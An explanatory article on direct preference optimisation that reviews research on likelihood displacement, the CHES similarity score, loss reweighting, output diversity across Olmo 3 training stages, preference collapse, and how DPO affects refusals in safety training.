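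For longer responses, the hidden embeddings matter as well, because the model computes a new one before each token. The rate of change of log π(y+) then includes, again multiplied by w,

Σ a⁺ · (h⁺ · h⁺′) − Σ a⁻ · (h⁺ · h⁻)

The first sum covers every pairing of two positions in y+, including each position with itself, and the second covers every pairing of a position in y+ with one in y−. The coefficients a⁺ and a⁻ depend on the model's next-token probabilities at the two positions and lie between −2 and 2. When they are positive, similarity between the hidden embeddings of y+ and y− pushes the probability of y+ down.

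The analysis makes a strong simplification by treating every hidden embedding as a free parameter that training can move independently. In a real model, one network computes all the embeddings, so a change for one text affects others. The theorems also describe only the direction of change at a given moment, not where training ends up.

In datasets with several prompts, again for one-token responses, an additional pair can make y+ less likely if y+ is its dispreferred answer, or even if its answers are unrelated to y+. For example, a pair that trains the model to prefer "Sure" to "Perhaps" also tends to make "Sure" more likely on a prompt where the preferred answer is "No", provided the model represents the two prompts similarly. This can make "No" less likely. Razin and colleagues found that hidden embeddings of different prompts almost always had positive dot products, so this kind of interference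 is likely to be common.

### The CHES score

The coefficients a⁺ and a⁻ are awkward to calculate, but on average more than 69 per cent of them were positive in the models and datasets that Razin and colleagues checked. They therefore set them all to 1. Let S₊ be the sum of the hidden embeddings along y+, and S₋ the sum along y−. The centered hidden embedding similarity score of the pair is

CHES = S₊ · S₋ − ‖S₊‖²

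A higher score means the two responses are more similar, and should mean a larger fall in the likelihood of y+. The score is S₊ · S₋ − ‖S₊‖², which has the same form as g+ · g− − ‖g+‖², the expression that determines whether one DPO update makes y+ less likely, but uses hidden embeddings instead of gradients. If S₊ is (1, 0), the score is 1 when S₋ is (2, 1) and −1 when S₋ is (0, 1).

Computing the score takes one pass of the model over the dataset and no training. The score depends on the model as well as the text, so a pair that is safe for one model may be a problem for another.

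However, the score doesn't predict which responses will become more likely. Razin and colleagues derive a formula for this too, but its coefficients can be positive or negative, and they could not find a general pattern. A high score is therefore a sign that y+ may become less likely, but it doesn't show whether the result will be benign.

The score ignores the nearly one in three coefficients that are not positive, so its usefulness has to be tested in practice. The team scored 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and the human-labelled pairs in AlpacaFarm. For each model and dataset, they formed five subsets of 512 pairs, taken from the lowest scores, the highest scores and around the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. They ran one pass of DPO on each subset separately and measured the change in the average log probability of its preferred responses.

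On UltraFeedback, subsets with higher scores produced more displacement in every model, without exception. The highest-scoring subsets produced severe displacement, while on the lowest-scoring subsets the preferred responses became more likely, as intended. Results were similar on AlpacaFarm and with IPO in place of DPO.

Two other measures of similarity failed the same test: the edit distance that Pal and colleagues had suggested, adjusted for length, and the dot product between the final hidden embeddings of the two responses. Neither tracked the size of the change in likelihood, and the preferred responses became more likely in almost every subset chosen by either measure. A small edit distance can cause displacement, but on ordinary preference data it is a poor predictor of where displacement will occur.

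### The link with response length

y− was often longer than y+ in pairs with high CHES scores and usually shorter in pairs with low scores. This follows from how current models represent text. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99 per cent of the dot products between hidden embeddings of different responses were positive, so each extra token in y− tends to raise the score.

In the extreme case where every hidden embedding is the same vector h, and the responses have n₊ and n₋ tokens,

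CHES = n₊ · (n₋ − n₊) · ‖h‖²

The score is then positive whenever y− is longer, regardless of content. The tests on 512-pair subsets used this plain version of the score, so they can't separate the effect of similarity from that of length. Length may be a real cause of displacement, since the update pushes down more tokens when the dispreferred response is longer. But filtering a dataset by the plain score will mostly keep pairs whose preferred response is longer, which could teach the model to be wordy.

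Razin and colleagues therefore use a different version for filtering, which averages the hidden embeddings instead of summing them. This version is zero when all the embeddings are identical, whatever the lengths of the responses. They applied it to refusal training, where DPO on the model's own answers had lowered refusal rates, and found that filtering prevented the drop.

### Adding weight to the preferred response

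Pal and colleagues' own repair changes the loss and leaves the data alone. DPO-Positive (DPOP) subtracts a penalty from the DPO logit whenever y+ is less likely than it was under the reference model:

u_DPOP = u − β · λ · max(0, log π_ref(y+ | x) − log π_θ(y+ | x))

In the earlier example with two refusals and a harmful answer, the refusing model and the harmful model both had a DPO loss of 0.54. With λ = 5, the refusing model's loss is unchanged, because refusal A became more likely. The harmful model's loss rises to 1.18, above the starting value of 0.69.

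DPOP rules out that model, but its penalty disappears once y+ is back at its original probability, so it does not control where the probability taken from y− goes. If refusal A stays at 0.50, refusal B falls from 0.30 to 0.01 and the harmful answer rises from 0.20 to 0.49, the DPOP loss is again 0.54, although the model now gives the harmful answer about half the time.

A more common repair is the added fine-tuning term that Cho and colleagues examined, also called the negative log-likelihood of y+:

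L = L_DPO − λ · log π_θ(y+ | x)

Razin and colleagues prove that for a single pair this adds λ · ‖g+‖² to the rate at which log π(y+) changes, where g+ is the gradient of log π(y+). The extra term is never negative, so it always works against displacement.

But it can also raise y−. Take the gradients from the earlier example of a single update, g+ = (1, 0) and g− = (2, 1), and let β = 0.1. At the start of training the DPO part of the update has a weight of 0.05, and the two log probabilities change in proportion to

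- for y+: −0.05 + λ
- for y−: −0.15 + 2λ

Under plain DPO, where λ is zero, both responses become less likely. When λ exceeds 0.05, y+ becomes more likely. When it exceeds 0.075, y− does too, because anything that makes y+ more likely also helps a response this similar. Only a narrow range of λ makes y+ more likely and y− less likely, which is one reason Cho and colleagues found the constant hard to choose. In safety training, y− may be a harmful answer, so setting λ too high could make that answer more likely.

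### Choosing the weights during training

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, work out this range in general. They observe that every loss that depends only on the two log probabilities produces an update of the form

d₊ · g+ − d₋ · g−

The gradients depend on the model and the data. The loss determines only their two weights, d₊ and d₋, called incentives. DPO and IPO always give both responses the same weight, while other losses set the weights separately. In DIL-BCE, for example, the weight on y− depends only on how far y− has moved from the reference model. The weight starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.05 once the log probability of y− has dropped by 3, so the downward push on y− fades regardless of what happens to y+.

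If ρ is the cosine of the angle between g+ and g−, and is positive, a small step leaves y+ no less likely and y− no more likely when

ρ · ‖g−‖ / ‖g+‖ ≤ d₊ / d₋ ≤ ‖g−‖ / (ρ · ‖g+‖)

Chen, Wu and colleagues call this interval the disentanglement band. Both responses become less likely when the ratio is below the band, and more likely when it is above. In the example, the band runs from 2 to 2.5 and DPO's ratio is 1, so both responses become less likely.

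Reweighting becomes less reliable as the two gradients become more alike, because ρ approaches 1 and the band narrows towards a single value. With ρ = 0.99 and gradients of equal length, the ratio has to lie between 0.99 and 1.01. Given the noise in ordinary training, no loss could reliably keep the ratio in that range.

Their method, reward calibration, rescales the two gradients so that the ratio is always ‖g−‖ / ‖g+‖, the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale. It works with any such loss and leaves the value of the loss unchanged. In the example, the changes in y+ and y− go from −1 and −3 under DPO to about +0.16 and −0.35. The preferred response now becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended, but the gap between them widens only about a quarter as fast. To save time, the method estimates the lengths of the gradients from the output layer and smooths the estimates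 over many steps. Training Mistral-7B took about 11.4 hours with reward calibration and 11 without.

The team trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and Anthropic's data. On Pythia 2.8B, both responses frequently became less likely under DPO and IPO. With calibration, runs on several losses more often kept y+ up while y− fell, usually after a brief initial phase. The effect on average benchmark scores was mixed:

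| Loss | Mistral-7B, plain | Mistral-7B, calibrated | Qwen2.5-7B, plain | Qwen2.5-7B, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.26 | 36.44 | 44.80 | 45.28 |
| CPO | 35.86 | 36.25 | 45.30 | 45.31 |
| DIL-BCE | 36.39 | 36.34 | 43.72 | 45.05 |
| DDRO | 16.53 | 36.34 | 45.25 | 45.20 |

CPO adds a likelihood term on y+, and DDRO, like DIL-BCE, treats the two responses separately. The two large gains on Mistral-7B are probably due to failed training runs without calibration. The uncalibrated DPO and DDRO models both scored 11.66 on MMLU-Pro and 22.70 on ARC, another multiple-choice test, roughly what guessing would achieve. Oddly, the DPO model still did as well as the others on school mathematics. Calibration seems able to rescue a run that would otherwise fail, but it does little for one that works. Chen, Wu and colleagues similarly describe it as a stabiliser for weak runs.

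The effect on open-ended answers was larger. With DeepSeek V3.2 as the judge, Pythia 2.8B had a win rate of 70.6 per cent with calibrated DPO and 51.4 per cent with calibrated DIL-BCE. Neither benchmark scores nor win rates measure whether a model refuses dangerous requests.

### Whether to discard similar pairs

If no choice of weights helps with very similar pairs, the simplest solution is to leave them out. Razin and colleagues recommend choosing pairs whose responses are clearly distinct, but acknowledge that they have not tested whether CHES filtering improves general instruction following.

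Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, object that discarding a similar pair also discards useful information about which response is better. They attribute the problem to the loss, which rewards a wider gap regardless of how it arises. They propose training on clear pairs with an existing method such as DPO, and on the remaining pairs with their own method, comparison-based preference optimisation (ComPO).

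For these pairs, ComPO makes many small random changes to the model's output layer instead of calculating the gradient of a loss. It checks whether each change made y+ more likely and y− less likely. Assuming that only a small share of the parameters matters, it then looks for the direction that best fits all the yes-or-no results and moves the model that way.

Unlike in DPO, a change that makes both responses less likely fails this check, even if it widens the gap between them. With g+ = (1, 0) and g− = (2, 1), the DPO step would fail. A move of (0.2, −1) would pass, because it changes the log probability of the preferred response by about +0.2 and that of the rejected response by about −0.6.

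ComPO can still extract information from similar pairs, but it needs more attempts because fewer random directions pass the check. The share that pass equals the angle between the two gradients divided by 360 degrees. In the example the angle is 27 degrees, so about 7 per cent pass, and when the cosine is 0.99, about 2 per cent do.

The two groups also mean slightly different things by similar pairs. Chen, Chen and colleagues select pairs to which the reference model gives similar probabilities, while the CHES score compares hidden embeddings. A refusal and a harmful answer can be equally likely and still have very different embeddings. DPO might work well on such a pair, and a CHES filter might keep it. So evidence that small-margin pairs are useful doesn't show that high-CHES pairs are useful too.

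Chen, Chen and colleagues report better results than existing methods, including higher length-adjusted win rates, on models from the Mistral, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They also report changes in the pairs' probabilities that are consistent with less displacement. Their convergence proof assumes that the yes-or-no checks agree with an underlying measure of alignment that nobody can observe.

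Discarding similar pairs probably does more harm on some tasks than on others. Two solutions to a mathematical problem may differ only in the one step that the model needs to learn. But if two refusals of the same dangerous request differ only in tone, a model that never learns which one people prefer is no less safe.

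## Where DPO narrows the range of outputs and where it does not

Likelihood displacement, which concerns the probability of particular responses, can change independently of output diversity, which is how much several answers to the same prompt differ. Suppose a model gives the preferred response half the time and each of ten other answers 5 per cent of the time. If training cuts the preferred response to 10 per cent and raises the others to 9 per cent each, the preferred response is much less likely but the answers are more varied. If training instead raises the preferred response to 90 per cent, there is no displacement, but most samples are identical.

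The exponential of the entropy, exp(−Σ p log p), measures this variety as an effective number of answers. It equals n when n answers are equally likely. In the example it starts at 6.3, rises to 11.0 in the first case and falls to 1.7 in the second. The squeezing effect lowers this number, but supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can too. Researchers have to measure diversity after each training stage to find out how much DPO contributes.

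### Measuring variety in wording and in meaning

A language model has too many possible responses to list, so researchers measure their range by sampling several answers to each prompt and comparing them. The answers can vary in wording (lexical diversity) and in meaning (semantic diversity). For example, "I can't help with that" and "Sorry, this is something I'm unable to assist with" are worded quite differently but mean almost the same thing.

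Karouzos and colleagues use four measures:

- Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) measures wording. It counts the different sequences of one to five tokens in the samples and divides by the number expected from random draws, which corrects for length.
- SBERT diversity measures meaning. A separate network, Sentence-BERT, turns each answer into a list of numbers, and the score is the average cosine distance between pairs of answers. It is 0 when all the answers mean the same.
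- The Vendi Score applies the exponential-of-entropy formula to the eigenvalues of the matrix of similarities between answers. The result is an effective number of different answers, from 1 up to the number sampled.
- NLI diversity measures logical agreement. A classifier estimates whether each answer implies or contradicts the others. The score is 0 if they all imply one another, 1 if they are neutral, and above 1 if contradictions outweigh implications.

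If 16 answers are all equally far apart, an SBERT score of 0.32 corresponds to a Vendi Score of 4.2, and 0.12 corresponds to 1.9. Both scores use the same embeddings, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks. They drew 16 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.6. Temperature divides the logits before the softmax, so values below 1 favour likely tokens. For Think models, they removed the written reasoning and compared only the final answers.

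The table gives the change in SBERT diversity at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's diversity. FT is supervised fine-tuning and RL is reinforcement learning.

| Task | Think FT | Think DPO | Think RL | Instruct FT | Instruct DPO | Instruct RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | −38 | −23 | −5 |
| Predicting program output (CRUXEval) | −60 | −8 | +6 | −9 | −63 | −3 |
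| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | −70 | −8 | +11 | −20 | −53 | −1 |
| Algebra (MATH-Algebra) | −63 | +5 | +1 | −10 | −42 | −9 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | −64 | −6 | 0 | −39 | +21 | −37 |
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | −56 | −6 | −1 | −49 | −9 | −4 |

Think ends with 38 per cent of the base model's semantic diversity and Instruct with 34 per cent, but the two models lose diversity in different ways. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the early loss in Think to its fine-tuning data, in which just two models wrote the answers. The Instruct data came from more sources.

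DPO removed less diversity from Think than from Instruct, partly because Think had less left to remove. But it also removed a smaller share of what remained, about a tenth in Think compared with more than a third in Instruct. Within Instruct, DPO removed the most diversity on tasks where fine-tuning had preserved most of it, such as CRUXEval. It removed little on stories because fine-tuning had already halved the diversity there. This suggests that DPO's effect on diversity depends a good deal on the state of the model beforehand.

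Karouzos and colleagues suggest that once a model has collapsed, both responses in a pair lie close to its typical answer, so the gradients are small. This explanation is less convincing because other models wrote the Think pairs, so the responses need not resemble the model's own typical answer, and the DPO weight starts at 0.5 for every pair anyway.

DPO raised semantic diversity on a few tasks. In Think, the increases were small and occurred on MATH-Algebra, geometry problems (+3) and the programming test MBPP (+1). In Instruct, diversity on GSM8K rose sharply, from 0.105 to 0.141. Accuracy also improved, and diversity among the correct answers rose from 0.098 to 0.137, so more mistakes do not explain the increase. Reinforcement learning then more than reversed it.

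Diversity of wording changed differently from diversity of meaning. Between fine-tuning and DPO, lexical diversity rose on 13 of the 15 tasks in Think and on 12 in Instruct. Over the whole of Think's training, the lexical score for stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while the semantic score fell from 0.54 to 0.20. On GSM8K and MATH-Algebra, however, both finished models had less varied wording than the base model. A developer who checked only for repeated phrases would miss most of the narrowing.

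Suppressing the reasoning that Think models write before answering did not restore the average variety of their answers, and it reduced their accuracy on GSM8K by 18 percentage points. Models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93 per cent of the base model's diversity, but they solved 50 to 61 per cent of GSM8K problems, compared with 93 per cent for the Think models.

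The study covers only one model family at one size. It also can't isolate the effect of the DPO loss, because the training stages differ in their data as well as their method. Instruct fine-tuning starts from the fine-tuned Think model, so the Instruct figure of −38 combines a loss of 62 points with a recovery of 24, and DPO acted on a model that had just regained some of its variety. The main comparisons all use one temperature. Switching the base model from its recommended sampling settings to those used in the study lowered its semantic diversity by 11 per cent, far less than fine-tuning did, but there is no such check for the trained models.

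### Fewer wrong answers, or fewer kinds of right answer

Some loss of variety is desirable. Wrong answers to a mathematical problem can differ in many ways, so a model that makes fewer mistakes will usually give more uniform answers. Karouzos and colleagues recalculated diversity using only the correct answers on six tasks with checkable results, to separate this effect from real narrowing.

By their estimate, 83 per cent of the fall in variety on IFEval, which tests following precise instructions, remained when they counted only correct answers. The share was 57 to 64 per cent for mathematics and 38 per cent for MBPP, a programming test. It was under 10 per cent for HumanEval, another programming test, so nearly all the variety lost there was in answers that didn't work.

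These shares cover all of post-training, and the DPO stage alone looks less favourable. On MATH-Algebra, DPO cut the semantic diversity of Instruct's answers from 0.132 to 0.071, and that of its correct answers from 0.110 to 0.067. Accuracy also fell, from 56 to 51 per cent, before reinforcement learning raised it to 71 per cent.

Narrowing also reduces the benefit of sampling several answers to the same question. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's GSM8K score by 24 percentage points, but Think's by only 0.4. Think had little room to improve, and its answers were so alike that the extra samples added almost no information.

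In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) measure "effective semantic diversity", which counts only distinct answers that meet a quality standard. Suppose two models each write 32 programs. If 10 of the first model's programs run and 9 of those do different things, it scores 9/32, or 0.28. If 28 of the second model's programs run and 14 of those do different things, it scores 14/32, or 0.44, even though a much larger share of its working programs are repeats.

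The study compared models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, including the Tülu versions, on 108 open-ended programming tasks and 100 story prompts. A program counted as valid if it ran on every test input and returned a value, and two programs counted as equivalent if their outputs matched on every input. A GPT model judged the quality and similarity of the stories.

DPO models had higher effective diversity than base models for both code and stories. Their advantage over fine-tuned models was clear for stories but not statistically significant for code. When the team ignored quality and compared only content, using embeddings for code and the GPT model's similarity ratings for stories, DPO models were less diverse than fine-tuned models on both. Among valid programs, preference-tuned models as a group, including those trained with reinforcement learning, produced more duplicates than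 fine-tuned models.

This agrees with the Olmo 3 results more than it first appears to. In both studies, preference-trained models can give a user more usable variety than a base model because so much more of their output is usable. But the standard for code was low, since a program that runs can still be bad. DPO was also applied after fine-tuning, so the advantage over base models includes the effect of fine-tuning.

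### Evidence that DPO does the most damage

Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, attribute more of the narrowing to DPO. They compared successive training stages of two older models, OLMo 7B and OLMo 2 7B, on a story-writing task. Each of the 53 prompts had at least 50 human-written stories. For every prompt, the models wrote 50 stories, each beginning with the first 20 tokens of a different human-written story.

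Diversity declined with each stage, though reinforcement learning made little difference. DPO had a much stronger effect than fine-tuning on recall and MAUVE, two measures that compare the models' stories with the human ones. Recall is the share of human stories that fall within the region of embedding space covered by the model's stories. MAUVE compares the two distributions as a whole, so it reflects both quality and variety.

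Karouzos and colleagues took their story prompts from the same dataset, but found that fine-tuning removed 49 to 56 points of diversity and DPO only 6 to 9. The measures partly explain the disagreement. SBERT diversity compares answers to a single prompt, while recall and MAUVE measure how well the stories from all the prompts together cover human writing. A model could write 50 different stories for each prompt and still omit styles that people use. The fine-tuning data also differed, and Peeperkorn and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1. Together, the two studies suggest that DPO can cause the largest loss of diversity, but whether it does depends on the earlier training and on the measure.

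Peeperkorn and colleagues also propose conformative decoding, a remedy that needs no retraining but requires running two models at once. It keeps only the tokens to which the trained model assigns high probability, then chooses among them using a weighted average of the trained and base models' log probabilities. With equal weights, it increased diversity within prompts for four of the five models tested, and it maintained quality as measured by how closely the stories resembled human ones. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which had lost the least diversity to begin with.

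### Preference collapse

The studies so far describe particular models, but other researchers have examined how much variety would survive if DPO or RLHF worked perfectly. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that even with a perfect reward model, the trained model's answers would not reflect how judges' preferences are divided, because the KL penalty carries over the reference model's leanings.

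Suppose 60 per cent of judges prefer an answer of "yes" to a contested question and 40 per cent prefer "no", but the reference model says "no" nine times as often as "yes". With β = 1, the optimal model multiplies the two ratios:

yes : no = (1/9) × (60/40) = 1/6

The trained model outputs "yes" 14 per cent of the time, although most judges prefer that answer. In the extreme case, if the reference model never outputs "yes", the trained model never does either, whatever the judges prefer. Xiao and colleagues call such an outcome preference collapse. They sampled pairs of answers from Llama 2 7B and OPT-1.3B and found that the reference model very often assigned nearly all of a pair's probability to one answer. They suspect that this is partly due to differences in length. Replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence doesn't remove the bias.

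DPO aims for the same optimum, but developers normally use a much smaller β, which creates the opposite problem. The ratio of the judges' preferences is raised to the power 1/β. With β = 0.1, a 60/40 split becomes a ratio of (1.5)¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, which outweighs the reference model's 9 to 1 preference for "no". The model therefore says "yes" 87 per cent of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives a more extreme example, in which the reference model gives both answers equally often. If 80 per cent of judges prefer one answer, the optimal model with β = 0.1 gives that answer 99.9999 per cent of the time.

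They extend the argument to word choice, suggesting that the optimal model would nearly always pick the same one of two synonyms, even if people barely care which it uses. This overstates the effect for moderate values of β. If people prefer one word 51 to 49, the model's choices split only 60 to 40 when β is 0.1, though they split 98 to 2 when β is 0.01.

### Separating entropy from reference fit

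Slocum and colleagues trace the problem to the KL penalty's two functions. The KL divergence is a cross-entropy minus an entropy:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π)

The cross-entropy, H(π, π_ref), is large when the model gives responses that the reference model considers unlikely. The entropy, H(π), is large when the model's responses are varied. RLHF uses the single constant β for both, so a developer who lets the model move further from the reference also reduces the reward for variety. Their method, soft preference learning, gives the entropy its own constant, α:

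maximise: average of r(x, y) + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

The same derivation as for DPO then produces a loss on pairs:

L = −log σ( α · log(π_θ(y+ | x) / π_θ(y− | x)) − β · log(π_ref(y+ | x) / π_ref(y− | x)) )

With α = β this is ordinary DPO. For two answers, the optimal ratio of their probabilities is the reference model's ratio to the power β/α, times the judges' ratio to the power 1/α. The yes-or-no example, in which 60 per cent of judges prefer "yes", shows the effect:

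| Method | α | β | How often the model says "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 1 | 14% |
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.1 | 87% |
| Soft preference learning | 0.2 | 0.1 | 72% |
| Soft preference learning | 1 | 0.1 | 55% |
| Entropy only | 1 | 0 | 60% |

The last row shows the remedy that Xiao and colleagues propose, which drops the reference model and rewards entropy alone. It reproduces the judges' split exactly, but it also removes the pressure to write ordinary language. When they applied it to OPT-1.3B, perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, was 2,344, compared with 7 under standard RLHF. They therefore reward entropy only for responses that are plausible under the reference model, and keep a KL-type penalty for the rest. With PPO, this version brought the model's preferences closer to the reward model's by 29 per cent for Llama 2 7B and 41 per cent for OPT-1.3B, on their own measure.

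Soft preference learning keeps the reference model but reduces its influence as α grows. The ratio α/β acts as a temperature on whole responses, so raising it flattens the distribution but keeps responses in the same order of likelihood as under DPO. Ordinary temperature flattens the distribution separately at each token, so errors accumulate over a long answer and the order of complete responses can change.

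Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral 7B Instruct on Anthropic's preference data and prompted it for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a family member. The DPO model repeatedly used the same name, gender and family relationship. Raising its sampling temperature to 1.4 added variety but also produced many strings that were not words. Soft preference learning with α/β = 2 increased variety by a similar amount with much less damage to the text. They also report that soft preference learning gave higher accuracy on difficult mathematical problems when the model is allowed many attempts, and better-calibrated confidence on multiple-choice questions.

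The best results came from values of α between β and 1. Quality fell above that range, possibly because some of the disagreement among judges is noise, which sharpening removes much as a majority vote would. The loss still depends on only one number per pair, the trained model's log-probability gap, so the preferred response can become less likely, as it can under DPO.

Matching the judges' split would be a mistake for refusals. Suppose 95 per cent of judges prefer a refusal to a harmful answer, and the reference model gives the two equal probability. A model that matched the judges would give the harmful answer one time in twenty, while the optimal DPO model with β = 0.1 would give it about once in six trillion times. The sharpening that makes refusals reliable also suppresses minority opinions on contested questions, so a single value of α is unlikely to suit both kinds of prompt.

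### Contested questions of value

The PRISM task in the Olmo 3 study uses prompts on subjects about which people legitimately disagree. On these prompts, Think and Instruct each kept only 22 per cent of the base model's semantic diversity. Fine-tuning caused most of the loss, removing 75 points in Think and 65 in Instruct, while DPO removed 3 and 11.

On the logical measure, the base model scored 1.09 on PRISM, meaning that its answers contradicted one another more than they agreed. Fine-tuning lowered the score to 0.93 in Instruct, which Karouzos and colleagues interpret as a narrowing of positions as well as wording. DPO then raised it to 0.97 in Instruct and from 1.04 to 1.07 in Think, so there is little sign that DPO made the models' positions more uniform on this task.

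None of these scores shows which opinions disappeared. Contradictory answers may reflect a range of views or plain inconsistency, as Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge. Similar answers can still be balanced, since a model that always sets out the main positions fairly would have low diversity across samples. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to identify the positions in each answer and compare them with the views people hold.

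TruthfulQA asks questions that many people answer with a common misconception, so the aim is accuracy rather than a balance of opinions. DPO removed 48 points of semantic diversity in Instruct and 13 in Think. It also lowered the share of questions with at least one correct answer among 16, from 24.0 to 20.8 per cent in Instruct and from 21.5 to 13.8 per cent in Think. Karouzos and colleagues argue that collapse amplifies errors when the most common answer is wrong, and note that majority voting lowered every model's score. But voting lowered the base model's score about as much as Think's, so the loss of correct answers at the DPO stage is stronger evidence.

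## What DPO does to refusals and harmful answers

DPO often makes a model safer when its training pairs contrast a safe answer with a harmful one. But in one experiment, most of the pairs contrasted one refusal with another, and the two models trained on them refused far fewer dangerous requests than before, even though the only goal of the training was to make them refuse such requests.

### Safety before and after DPO

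In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran ordinary DPO on three 7-billion-parameter chat models as a baseline for their own method. They used 20,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels helpfulness and safety separately. Half of the prompts were unsafe, and for these the preferred response was always safe and the other always unsafe.

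The table gives the share of unsafe prompts that each model answered safely, as judged by another language model, Qwen3-14B-Instruct. StrongREJECT is a set of harmful instructions, and XSTest is a test of excessive caution that also contains 200 unsafe prompts.

| Model | StrongREJECT, before DPO | StrongREJECT, after DPO | XSTest, before DPO | XSTest, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 80.5% | 84.0% | 82.5% | 81.5% |
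| Mistral 7B | 47.1% | 70.3% | 75.0% | 79.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 67.5% | 78.9% | 80.5% | 82.0% |

DPO improved every model on StrongREJECT, and the least safe model gained the most. The XSTest changes were small, ranging from two fewer safe answers to eight more.

The labels matter as much as the loss. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained a fine-tuned Alpaca 7B model in several ways on about 27,000 pairs from the same family of data. The harmless ratio below is the share of the model's answers to test prompts that a separate cost model, which scores harmfulness, classified as harmless.

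| Training | Harmless ratio |
|---|---|
| Before DPO | 45.3% |
| DPO on helpfulness labels | 36.0% |
| DPO on helpfulness labels, without pairs whose preferred response is unsafe | 48.9% |
| DPO on harmlessness labels | 73.0% |

The more helpful answer to a dangerous question is often the more dangerous one, so DPO on helpfulness labels made the model less safe. Removing the pairs whose preferred answer was unsafe reversed this decline but left the model little safer than it was before DPO.

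DPO's effect on safety can be hard to see in a full training recipe, where safety pairs are only a small part of the data. For example, Ettinger and colleagues found no consistent change in safety at Olmo 3's DPO stage.

DPO can also make a model safer but less fluent. In *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025), researchers trained a small add-on for an existing model, using a safer model's answers as the preferred responses and the original model's answers as the dispreferred ones. DPO alone improved safety but made the text worse. Supervised fine-tuning alone kept the text fluent but improved safety only a little, so they used fine-tuning first and then DPO.

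### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues showed that training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make "Yes" more likely. They then tested whether something similar could happen in safety training. They chose Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most dangerous requests, because developers often train such models further.

For each unsafe prompt in SorryBench, the researchers sampled two answers from each model. The benchmark's own judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal, and the researchers always preferred a refusal to a non-refusal. When both answers were of the same type, a reward model called PairRM picked the better one. They then trained each model on 85 per cent of its own pairs and kept the rest for testing.

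DPO cut Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent and Llama's from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. The rates on test prompts fell by similar amounts. The pairs contained only unsafe prompts, so a competing goal such as helpfulness cannot explain these drops.

For over 70 per cent of the prompts, both answers were refusals. After training, Llama wrote an email to recruit retired women into a pyramid scheme, although both answers to that prompt were refusals. The preferred answer began "I cannot write an email", the dispreferred answer began "I can't help you", and both ended with the same offer to help with something else.

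Pairs this similar cause displacement, and the average log probability of the preferred responses fell by 59.2 for Gemma and 48.1 for Llama. Breaking ties between two refusals at random produced similar results, so the choice of winner made little difference. Training with IPO instead of DPO also made the preferred responses less likely and the models less safe.

### Three remedies for the fall in refusals

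Razin and colleagues compared ordinary DPO with three alternatives:

- adding a supervised fine-tuning term on the preferred response;
- replacing the pairs with "gold" ones from SorryBench, whose responses came from a varied set of models and whose labels came from people;
- keeping only the 5 per cent of the original pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, which are those whose two responses the model represents least similarly.

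The table shows the average change in the log probability of preferred responses over three runs.

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Effect on refusal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | large fall |
| DPO with a fine-tuning term | +20.2 | +28.6 | no fall |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | no fall |
| DPO on CHES-filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | larger rise than with the fine-tuning term |

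The filtered pairs show that displacement can occur without a loss of safety. Their preferred responses still became much less likely, yet the models refused more often. Much of the lost probability must therefore have gone to other refusals, which makes the displacement benign. The fine-tuning term made the preferred responses more likely but raised refusal rates less. A developer choosing between these two remedies by the log probability of preferred responses would have picked the less effective one.

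The fine-tuning term trains the model to imitate every preferred response. This is likely a weakness because, when both answers in a pair comply with the request, the term trains the model to comply too.

Pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals tended to have higher CHES scores than pairs with one of each. Training on only the two-refusal pairs, or only the two-non-refusal pairs, lowered refusal rates, as training on the full dataset had. The filter therefore works largely by selecting pairs that contrast a refusal with a non-refusal. A developer could select such pairs from the judge's labels without calculating CHES scores, but that would not remove mixed pairs whose responses are too similar.

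There were probably few mixed pairs to select. If 74.4 per cent of Llama's sampled answers were refusals, and more than 70 per cent of pairs contained two refusals, then fewer than 9 per cent of pairs were mixed. The same calculation gives a limit of 21 per cent for Gemma. This fits the team's finding that the filter worked when it kept up to 15 per cent of the pairs, but refusal rates fell when it kept more.

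No model in the table was trained on a random 5 per cent of the pairs, so the comparison can't separate the effect of better data from the effect of less data. But the log probabilities of the preferred responses moved far enough to show that the filtered models were not simply undertrained.

### How general the fall in refusals is

The experiment covers two small models from 2024 and one benchmark. The training was not designed to preserve helpfulness, so the filtered models may also have become more likely to refuse harmless requests. Razin and colleagues do not claim that displacement always reduces safety, and they note that DPO has often worked well for general instruction following.

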